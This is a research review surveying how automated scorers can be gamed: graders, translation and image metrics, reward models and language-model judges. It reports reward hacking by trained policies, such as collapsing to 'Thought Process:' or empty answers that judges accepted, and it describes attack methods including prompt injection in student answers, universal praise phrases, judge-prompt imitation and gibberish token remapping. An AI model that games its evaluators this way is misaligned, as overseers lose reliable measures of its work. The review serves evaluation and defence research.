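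Some recent graders are still easy to game. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) tested ACTA, a grader that scored 0.98 out of 1 on real responses by F1, a measure that penalizes both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. ACTA accepted 6.1%, 18.9% and 43.5% of the artificial answers produced by three gaming strategies. The most successful strategy was to list as many plausible answers as possible, which any student with partial knowledge could do.

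Graders that use recent language models seem to resist the old tricks much better. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, altered 545 short answers to a test of teamwork and similar skills. Their system uses GPT-5 models to assess features of each answer, then predicts a mark from 1 to 5. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average mark from 3.11 to 2.82, whereas in an earlier study by Ravindran and Choi, the same change raised another neural grader's marks by 0.93 on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but barely changed the mark, and off-topic answers lost many marks. The only trick that helped was adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental, which raised the average to 3.28.

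Walsh and Ivan, who work for Acuity Insights, built the grader themselves and did not have people re-mark the altered answers. More importantly, they chose every change in advance. The speech experiment would also have looked reassuring if Raina and colleagues had tried only random phrases. Graders that follow instructions also have a weakness that e-rater did not. *Important: You should give me full credits!* (2026) tests them with attacks that are both prompt injection and evasion, planting commands in student answers, such as a claim that the rubric now gives full marks to everyone.

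### Translation

BLEU, the traditional metric for machine translation, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. It gives a low score to a good translation that uses different words, so researchers trained neural networks to predict human ratings instead.

One of these, BLEURT, feeds the translation and the reference into BERT together. BERT turns the pair into a list of numbers v, and the score is a weighted sum of them,

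score = w · v + b,

where training adjusts w, b and BERT itself to match human ratings. COMET also takes the source sentence. It encodes the source, translation and reference separately, and a small network predicts the rating from these encodings and the differences between them.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models against several metrics, one at a time. For each source sentence, the model produced 12 candidate translations, the metric scored them, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. (Training against a reward model, the subject of the next section, works on the same principle.)

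For English to German, the average BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell by 100%. The model had started translating unrelated sentences as the same clumsy hotel review in German, which praised the location and the staff. It produced one version of the review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and an almost identical one for another 386. BLEURT scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, and the review scored between 0.83 and 0.90 when the reference was "123", the letter "a" or a wish for sunshine. BLEURT doesn't use the source sentence, so the review scores well whatever the source is.

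The translation model's training data contained many hotel reviews, which made it easy for the model to produce such sentences. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT did not penalize them because its own training data came from similar collections. BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, had a different universal translation, the word "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. Training against COMET caused no such collapse. The COMET score rose by 13% and BLEU fell by 15%, but the fall in BLEU could just mean that the model was choosing different words. Training against BLEURT caused no collapse either when the translations were into English.

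The researchers detected the failures by comparing metrics, without human raters, and they acknowledge that this would miss a flaw that all the metrics share. The hotel review, however, is obviously mistranslated.

Some newer metrics still fail on very simple inputs. According to *Remedy-R* (2025), XCOMET, a successor to COMET, scored empty translations at 73.8% and copies of the untranslated source at 82.0%. The paper's own metric, also called Remedy-R, generates written reasoning before each score, and it scored empty translations near zero.

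In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) altered the reference instead of the translation. This isn't evasion, because a translator doesn't control the reference, but it tests whether a metric detects that something is wrong. When they put wrong names into the reference, the score for the same translation rose in 27% of cases with XCOMET and in 23% with MetricX-24, another recent metric. Native speakers preferred the original reference in 99.8% of comparisons across all seven types of error, so the altered references were clearly worse.

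For names, though, the score from chrF, which only counts shared character sequences, rose by an average of 43 points on a 100-point scale. Changing a name should not raise the score that much, so the altered references may have differed from the originals in some other way.

### Summaries and corrected grammar

Metrics for other kinds of text have been vulnerable to equally crude attacks. *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring* (2022) presents a system built to game three popular summary metrics at once, which produces significantly worse summaries. According to the paper, the attack is easy to detect.

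*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tries to inflate the scores of metrics that check a summary against its source. It appends phrases with no factual content, such as "The summary entails information in the document." These phrases cannot make a summary more accurate, so any gain in the score must be an error, and the test needs no human raters.

An attacker can exploit the formula behind SOME, a metric for grammar correction, because it gives preservation of the original meaning a weight of only 0.02, compared with 0.55 for grammar and 0.43 for fluency. The attack in *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) therefore ignores meaning. It searches 1,157,370 sentences for the one with the best combined score for grammar and fluency, then submits that sentence as the correction of every input.

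Metrics are more reliable on nonsense that wasn't designed to fool them. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) reports on a competition in writing meeting minutes, where 45 of the 91 sets of minutes checked belonged to the wrong meeting. Almost all the metrics gave these minutes much lower scores. The main exception was a grammar score, which doesn't depend on whether the minutes match the meeting.

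### Images and video

In *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023), Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues ran nine attacks against 15 metrics that score a picture without comparing it to an original. Most of the attacks could change each pixel by up to 10/255, or about 4% of the range from black to white. Two of the three universal perturbations could change each pixel by up to 25/255.

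The researchers rescaled the metrics so that unaltered images scored between 0 and 1. Averaged over all the attacks, the gain in score ranged from 0.10 for MANIQA to 2.59 for FPR, with a median of 0.33. On FPR, the typical attacked image therefore scored far above the best unaltered one.

The attacks differed widely in their effects, which the averages do not show. Two of the three universal perturbations lowered MANIQA's scores, which helps to explain its first place. Attacks that took several gradient steps on each image raised MANIQA's scores considerably, and another metric, CLIP-IQA, was more robust to most of these. A developer choosing a metric therefore needs to know which kind of attack to expect.

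Antsiferova and colleagues used simple formulas that measure how much an image differs from the original and count any change as damage. They did not ask viewers whether the pictures looked better or worse, so although the attacks probably didn't improve the pictures, the study doesn't confirm this.

More recent scorers use language models that accept images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) tested six such scoring methods on 750 AI-generated images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. An existing attack, Chain of Attack, changed average scores, which ranged from 64 to 89, by at most 1.1 points. This may be due more to a weak attack than to robust scorers, as it was when plain gradient descent failed against neural PDF detectors.

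### Where the task changes the outcome

These scorers all relied on features that usually accompany quality, such as rare words or fluent sentences, and the attacks produced those features without the quality. The attacks worked best when the attacker had no content to preserve. BABEL's essays and the hotel review could contain anything that scored well, whereas swapping a few words in a real essay had little effect.

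Learned evaluators are harder to game when the task has a narrow range of right answers. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026), a language model compares each response with a known correct answer, and attempts to game it lowered the score in almost every experiment. But a known answer is not enough, since attacks also worked on BLEURT, which had a reference translation, and on ACTA, which marked short factual answers.

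Attackers' access to the scorer varies by task. Translation and image metrics are often public software, so a developer who wants to win a competition can run them millions of times and compute their gradients. An exam candidate can rarely do either with an essay grader.

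## How easily are reward models misled?

Developers mainly use a reward model to train another language model to get higher scores. This ordinary training searches for the reward model's errors much as an attacker would, though the result is reward hacking, not evasion. A reward model therefore faces something like an attack whenever developers use it this way, whereas an essay grader is attacked only if a student decides to cheat.

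*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical step of such training. As in Yan and colleagues' translation experiment, the model in training (called the policy) writes several answers to one prompt. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four answers score 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the one with 3 is a padded answer that deserved a 1. Training will encourage padding, although the right score would have put that answer below average and discouraged it. The next batch will then contain more padded answers for the reward model to overrate.

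Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The policy π is then trained to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the reward model's score, π₀ is the model before training and β sets the size of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's answers, measured in nats. It is zero if the policy behaves as it did before training. If the policy always gives an answer that the original model gave once in 1,000 tries, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

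### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy learns to score higher on a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies for it.

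They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The alternative was reinforcement learning, mostly without a penalty. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true score followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

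where a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at d = a/b, twice as far out. The proxy's own score kept rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

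Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, choosing answers with high proxy scores would still raise the true score, but by less than the proxy score. With equal variances, it would rise half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, such as extremely long ones, where extra length no longer indicates quality.

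Larger proxies and more preference data both improved the results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. More surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. The researchers warned against extrapolating from this result, because none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Their setup also leaves out the mistakes of human judges.

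Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models and a 70-billion-parameter judge, to find out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. The achievable gain in true score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation risks doing harm. More data helps very slowly. Where data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

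Training methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

### Rewarding gibberish

An attacker can run the same kind of training on purpose. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) did this to see whether text that any reader would dismiss as nonsense could get a high score. Their target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how reliably reward models prefer better answers.

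Ordinary reinforcement learning is not good at finding such text, because a language model starts out writing fluently and training changes it gradually. Zhang and colleagues solved this by remapping the attacking model's tokens. A language model outputs a series of numbers, and a vocabulary list gives the token for each. If the number for "dog" in one list stands for a code fragment in another, a story about a dog turns into nonsense when decoded with the second list.

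They tried two mappings. In "identity token mapping", the attacking model was Qwen3-8B, and they decoded its token numbers with the Llama reward model's vocabulary. In "random permutation", the attacking model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares the reward model's vocabulary, so they shuffled the vocabulary list once and kept that order throughout.

At each step of the attack, the model writes eight answers to each of 64 prompts. The mapping turns each answer into gibberish, which the reward model scores as a reply to the original prompt. The training algorithm then raises the probability of the original tokens in answers whose gibberish versions scored above the average for their prompt. These scores are the only feedback, so the attacker doesn't need the reward model's parameters or gradients. The training uses no KL penalty.

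Zhang and colleagues trained the attack on 10,000 prompts from real users, then tested it on 100 other prompts, with eight answers to each. An answer counted as a success if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They also attacked a Qwen reward model from the same series, with the two attacking models swapped.

| Text scored | Llama reward model: mean score | Success rate | Qwen reward model: mean score | Success rate |
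|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Identity token mapping | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Random permutation | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one permutation answer repeated strings such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" and scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Permutation answers outscored the references by 26.3 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of that size implies odds of more than 200 billion to one in favor of a person preferring the gibberish.

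The reward model gives most gibberish a low score, and only a search finds the exceptions. The random-token results therefore rule out the simplest explanation, that the model gives high scores to anything unfamiliar, much as Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier confidently labelled noise. Before training, the permuted answers averaged −18.15 and beat the reference about 1% of the time, so the remapping is not enough by itself either.

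The high scores can also depend on length. Zhang and colleagues cut the identity-mapping answers short and scored what was left. Answers cut to 1,792 tokens averaged about 7, while those at the full 2,048 averaged above 30. A shorter limit on answers would have stopped these particular texts, but an attacker could train again under the new limit.

The published identity-mapping example also repeats a reserved marker from the Llama vocabulary, probably because the mapping sends every out-of-range number to the vocabulary's last entry. Real answers would hardly ever contain this marker, so a filter could remove it. Such a filter would probably not help against the permutation attack, whose published example is largely ordinary code words and fragments of other languages.

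### Attacks in natural language

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) had already used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, in a method called Adv-RM. The attacker wrote without remapping, so its answers were mostly readable. This makes a successful attack harder to identify than it is with gibberish, because a readable answer with a high score might actually be good.

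They dealt with this by using a second reward model. The attacker looks for answers that maximise

r₁ − λ·r₂, with r₁ above the average for ordinary answers,

where r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the other model's score and λ is greater than 1. A large disagreement suggests that the answer is unlike the training data, and the extra weight on r₂ favours answers that the second model considers bad. The weighting matters a great deal. In a test with a simulated judge, equal weights reduced the success rate under a strict criterion from 92.9% to 16.4%.

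Four human annotators compared the attacker's answers with ordinary ones, without knowing which method had produced them. An attack counted as successful if the target preferred one answer and the annotators preferred the other. The success rate was 100% against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% against Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% against Nemotron 340B. Replacing words with synonyms succeeded only 13–20% of the time. When a language model judged the answers instead of the annotators, the success rate against Llama-Nemotron was only 24%, perhaps because the attacks misled the judge as well.

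Each target had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron did not penalise nonsense in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B gave higher scores to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one target transferred weakly, if at all, to the others. Adv-RM also misses bad answers that both reward models overrate.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes a method for finding a reward model's errors without a second reward model. The method builds an answer one token at a time, choosing from likely continuations the one that pushes the score in the wrong direction. It can find both good answers that the reward model underrates and bad answers that it overrates, and the researchers then retrain the model on both.

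### Small edits that reverse a preference

An attacker who has to preserve an existing answer may only need to close a narrow gap between two answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* measured how often paraphrases and added phrases reverse a model's preference. Its targets included the Llama-based Skywork model that Zhang and colleagues attacked. On pairs about harmlessness that this model had judged correctly, up to 15 rounds of paraphrasing reversed 41.0% of its preferences. Adding a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one reversed 36.0%, counting a preference as reversed if any of five pairs of phrases worked.

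On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, the rates were 63.1% and 85.0%. These rates are less alarming than they look, because the model had scored the true answer higher in only 28.4% of the original pairs, and in many of those it may have done so by a small margin.

Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety, still reversed 53.2% of its correct harmlessness verdicts after paraphrasing and 76.0% after the added phrases. The study also included a model with a planted backdoor. In that model, the backdoor's trigger word reversed 92.5% of harmlessness verdicts, while evasion by paraphrasing reversed only 30.7%.

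### Reward models that grade each step

Process reward models score each step of a solution, which might seem to make them harder to mislead. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on mathematics. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which estimate after each step the chance that the solution will succeed. The researchers used the last estimate as the overall score. The third was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that looks for errors, so its lowest step score was the overall score. All scores run from 0 to 1.

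Tiwari and colleagues began with passive edits, which are made without any search against the model. Rephrasing a solution, or making it wordier or more concise, should barely affect its score, and these edits changed the average by no more than 0.04 on either 7B model. Errors should have lowered the average sharply, but often did not. Inserting an invented assumption lowered the Qwen model's average by 0.78 but the Skywork model's by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's score by just 0.07. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the Skywork model is better at noticing when a solution belongs to a different question, but its average fell less than the Qwen model's in that test, by 0.20 compared with 0.32.

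Next, they searched for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. They let each position hold a blend of every token in the vocabulary, followed the gradient, and gradually penalised blending until each position held a single token. They optimised the tokens on eight flawed solutions from 2024 and then tested them on eight from 2025.

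| Process reward model | 2024 solutions, original | With 100 added tokens | 2025 solutions, original | With the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The tokens that misled the smallest model were typically formatting marks and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The larger Skywork model mostly resisted, and the Qwen model's score fell. Tiwari and colleagues think scoring by the worst step protected the Qwen model, since raising one step's score lowered others. However, the drop may only show that the search for misleading tokens was weak.

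Reinforcement learning produced a more effective attack. The researchers trained a small language model on AIME problems with the Qwen model's score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The score depends on the worst step in a response, so this response received a perfect score because it contains no mistake.

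When a policy was trained against the 1.5B Skywork model, its reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 4%. A policy this small could hardly have solved many AIME problems, but its reward should not have risen so far without better answers. To measure how much of the increase came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from wording alone.

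### Would gibberish arise in real training?

The token-mapping attack arguably has little to do with real training. No developer scrambles a model's vocabulary, and Zhang and colleagues left out the KL penalty, which sharply lowers the reward for improbable text.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) support this with figures in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They searched for a string of tokens that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The starting language model would write their best string with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers would produce the same divergence. Always writing the string would produce a divergence of about 1,340 nats. Even a gain of 26 points, like that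 of the permutation attack, would then outweigh the KL penalty only if β were below about 0.02.

Bukharin and colleagues also found that ordinary over-optimisation rarely produces nonsense. They trained a policy for three times as long as was best for its true quality, and it still often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

The objection therefore holds for long gibberish, provided the penalty is large enough. But the penalty depends on how improbable an answer was before training, not on how bad it is, and some worthless answers are quite probable. If the original model gave an empty answer one time in 1,000, a policy that always gives one has a divergence of only 6.9 nats. With β = 0.05, the penalty is about a third of a point.

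Training runs do collapse in this way. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect verifiers, cites an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs against a learned yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers and within about 170 steps. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) saw a policy discover single symbols and gibberish that a verifier accepted as correct, during ordinary reinforcement learning with no remapping. They had fine-tuned this verifier, which made it more accurate on a fixed test set, but the version without fine-tuning produced the better policy. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a test environment for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code until the language model checking them gave false passes. Adding a style check stopped the agent from doing this.

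The penalty is also a blunt instrument against errors in fluent text. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked like stopping the training early, and at any given divergence the true score was no better with the penalty than without it. (They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.)

In theory, the KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose one in a million of the original model's answers wrongly gets a score of a million. A policy that gives this answer once in a thousand tries gains about 1,000 points of average reward while diverging from the original model by less than 0.01 nats. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed, which suggests that this failure was unlikely for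 them. They add that capping the reward would prevent it.

Developers also use reward models to rank finished answers and to select training data. These systems apply no KL penalty to text from outsiders, so an outsider can submit even the most improbable gibberish without its improbability lowering the score.

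## How easily are language-model judges misled?

Someone who writes a text for a language-model judge can try to mislead it with persuasion, commands or strings with no obvious meaning.

Raina, Liusie and Gales were the first to study such attacks systematically, in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024). They adapted the method that Raina and Gales had used against the spoken English test in 2020, and searched for one short phrase that raises the score of any text.

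### Universal phrases

The texts came from two public collections, one with 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles and the other with six possible replies to each of 60 conversations. The judge rated each text from 1 to 5. A language model assigns a probability P(k) to each possible mark k, and the researchers used the average mark,

score = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5).

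If a judge assigns a 60% probability to a mark of 4 and 40% to a mark of 3, it outputs the weighted average, 3.6. This average responds to small changes that don't alter the most likely mark, so it guides a search well.

The researchers ran a greedy search on FlanT5-xl, a small surrogate model with 3 billion parameters, adding one word at a time from an English word list. The search used only 40 summaries or 24 replies, and the tests used different articles and conversations.

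Adding a four-word phrase to summaries raised their average score for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74. When only one of an article's 16 summaries had the phrase, its average rank improved from 8.5 to 1.03, so nearly any summary could be made to rank first. The same method raised the average score for conversation replies from 2.93 to 4.63. The words were mostly rare terms of praise, such as "superexcellently", and an attacker could use them without understanding the judge.

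The researchers then tried the phrases on larger models not used in the search. On summaries, the phrase raised Llama2-7B's average score from 3.74 to 4.44, but GPT-3.5's fell from 3.76 to 3.52 and Mistral-7B's from 1.92 to 1.83. Phrases for conversations transferred better. Llama2-7B's average rose only from 2.32 to 3.09, but that was enough to rank nearly every altered reply first. With GPT-3.5, the first three words raised the average from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding the fourth lowered it to 2.36. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases may fit the surrogate too closely.

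Their abstract claims that these models give the maximum score whatever the text, which goes well beyond most of the figures. (For one criterion, the continuity of a conversation, the published results for GPT-3.5 and FlanT5 are identical in every cell, so one set is probably a copying mistake.)

### Why comparison may be harder to fool

The attack on FlanT5 was much weaker when the judge compared two texts instead of scoring them. Adding four words to a summary raised the average probability that the judge would prefer it from 50.0% to 51.3%. The probability reached 57.1% when the judge compared summaries only on their consistency with the article, and about 54% for conversations.

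One possible reason is the order of the texts. The judge outputs "A" if it prefers the first text and "B" if it prefers the second, and Raina and colleagues averaged its verdicts over both orders. A phrase that simply makes "A" more likely helps the attacker in one order and hurts equally in the other. They tested this by always putting the altered summary in the same position and searching for a new phrase. The summary's chance of winning rose from 41.5% to at most 50.0% in first position, and from 58.5% to 62.6% in second. These gains are still modest, so the order of the texts can't be the main reason.

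Another possibility is that FlanT5 was a better judge when comparing than when scoring. On overall summary quality, the correlation with human rankings was 0.55 for its comparisons and only 0.25 for its scores. It may be easy to shift a score that has little to do with quality. But on conversations, the two methods were about equally accurate, and comparison still resisted the attack far better.

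Raina and colleagues favour the explanation that a phrase can get a high score by exploiting some odd region of the input space, but in a comparison it also has to work against whatever text it is compared with. This seems plausible, though they didn't test it separately. They also measured comparison mainly with one small model and one search method, so it remains unclear whether a different kind of attack would do better.

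### One reply that wins every comparison

A different kind of attack did better. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models", programs that ignore the question and always return the same text, to three benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, and MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10. A reply unrelated to the question should lose every comparison, so the experiment needs no human raters.

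The first attempts used persuasive replies that claimed to meet every criterion or told the judge which answer to choose. These replies won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval.

The researchers then wrote a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, with a made-up question and empty answers. GPT-4 apparently treated the imitation as the real material. They designed the reply so that this confusion made it win in either order, and swapping the answers therefore gave no protection. Finally, they added a prefix and improved it by random search, making small changes and keeping those that helped. The attacker could not see the benchmark's questions, so the search used four to ten questions from another source.

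| Benchmark | Best verified model, October 2024 | Constant reply | Constant reply with searched prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

AlpacaEval's length adjustment, meant to stop long answers from winning unfairly, helped the attack because the constant reply was short. Without the adjustment, the final win rate was 76.9%.

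The layout trick alone hardly worked on two Llama-3 judges, winning 2.9% of comparisons with the 8B model and 0.4% with the 70B model. Zheng and colleagues think these models may be harder to confuse with false instructions because they follow instructions less well than GPT-4. But a longer search for the prefix raised the win rates to 95.4% and 95.1%. The 70B judge was misled this often even though, on ordinary answers, it had agreed with the majority of human annotators 68.8% of the time, slightly more often than individual humans did (65.7%).

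The two studies are consistent. Comparison protects against a phrase that makes a text seem better, because the judge can still compare that text with its rival. The null model's reply instead made the judge compare the wrong things.

### Empty replies that pass as correct

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a simpler weakness, which they found by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 30,000 questions. For each answer, the judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saw the question and a correct reference answer, and returned YES for a reward of 1 or NO for a reward of 0.

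During the run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the model moved rapidly away from its original behaviour. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. It replied with only "Thought Process:" to 94.3% of them, and most of its other replies were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the replies correct.

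The training did include a KL penalty, but with β set to only 0.01, which was probably far too weak to prevent the collapse.

Zhao and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by submitting ten trivial replies to a range of judges, using five sets of questions with known answers. Four of the replies were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". None of the ten contains an answer, so every acceptance is an error.

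The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these replies. Multi-subject RLVR is a set of factual and commonsense questions, and MATH contains school competition problems.

| Judge | "Thought process:" on Multi-subject RLVR | "Thought process:" on MATH | Blank space on MATH | Average, all replies and datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0% | 88.7% | 92.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 87.8% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
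| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 22.3% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 24.2% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 23.8% | 57.7% | 12.4% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Claude 4 looks almost immune on the first dataset, but it accepted a blank space as the solution to more than half of the MATH problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also varied by dataset, accepting almost none of the replies on AIME problems but up to 37.3% on GSM8K, a set of much easier arithmetic questions.

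Ordinary tests of these judges revealed few problems. On 500 real answers, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with human verdicts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Other replies besides these ten also work. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million sentences and words for ones similar to three of the English replies. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." for 50.0% of GSM8K questions. Small differences in wording mattered a lot. GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" 36.6% of the time but "The solution" only 7.6%.

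Later work cited in *Checking the Checkers* searched for tokens among those the judge itself was likely to output. The tokens it found produced false acceptance rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. *Checking the Checkers* treats these rates as an upper bound. More realistic tokens, added to the end of an answer, produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on Llama-based judges and at most 23% on judges based on Qwen and Gemma.

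A researcher can exploit a judge's errors without meaning to. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that generating many outputs and keeping the one the judge rates most strongly may simply select the judge's mistakes, much as best-of-n sampling does with a reward model.

### Do judges solve the question themselves?

Surprisingly, a judge given the correct answer can still accept a lone colon as a response. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes departed from its instructions, solved the question itself and compared its own solution with the reference. If those two match, the judge may output YES without using the submitted answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges in general may make this mistake.

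They tested the idea by removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the reply and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The researchers call this a partial validation. It isn't proof, because removing the question also makes the prompt shorter and makes it more obvious that the task is to compare two texts. (Several of the judges in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study that tries to predict which weaknesses training will exploit, also work without the question.)

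Another of their experiments better tests whether judges solve the questions themselves, although they ran it for a different purpose. They told some judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, and took the majority of five verdicts. A judge that solves the questions itself should then accept empty replies to easy questions, where its solution matches the reference, and reject them on hard ones. Qwen2.5-7B fit this pattern. With reasoning, its false acceptance rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K, but only from 3.9% to 4.2% on AIME. LLaMA3-8B with reasoning accepted 77.9% of the empty replies on GSM8K and between 5.4% and 11.0% on AIME, depending on the reply.

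But self-solving cannot be the only cause. Without reasoning, LLaMA3-8B accepted 82.0% of the empty replies on AIME, and it could hardly have solved so many such hard problems. A general tendency to answer YES seems more likely there. *Checking the Checkers* cites a language-model verifier that wrongly accepted 33.6% of answers on a set of maths problems and wrongly rejected 16.2%, though some verifiers wrongly reject more often than they wrongly accept. Claude 4 doesn't fit the pattern neatly either, since it averaged 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME. Perhaps it was more likely to start solving hard problems.

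Judges may make a similar mistake with answers that are nearly right. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof that draws a conclusion from two facts but omits the rule connecting them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently filling in the missing rule. Such a judge would be too generous to an honest student, and an attacker can exploit the same habit by submitting an empty answer.

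Self-solving may also help explain why larger judges were often more vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest rarely accepted the empty replies, but its verdicts on real answers were close to random. Errors rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The researchers suggest that the smallest model mostly matches text literally, the next ones detect vague similarities, the middle ones compare answers properly, and the largest solve the question themselves.

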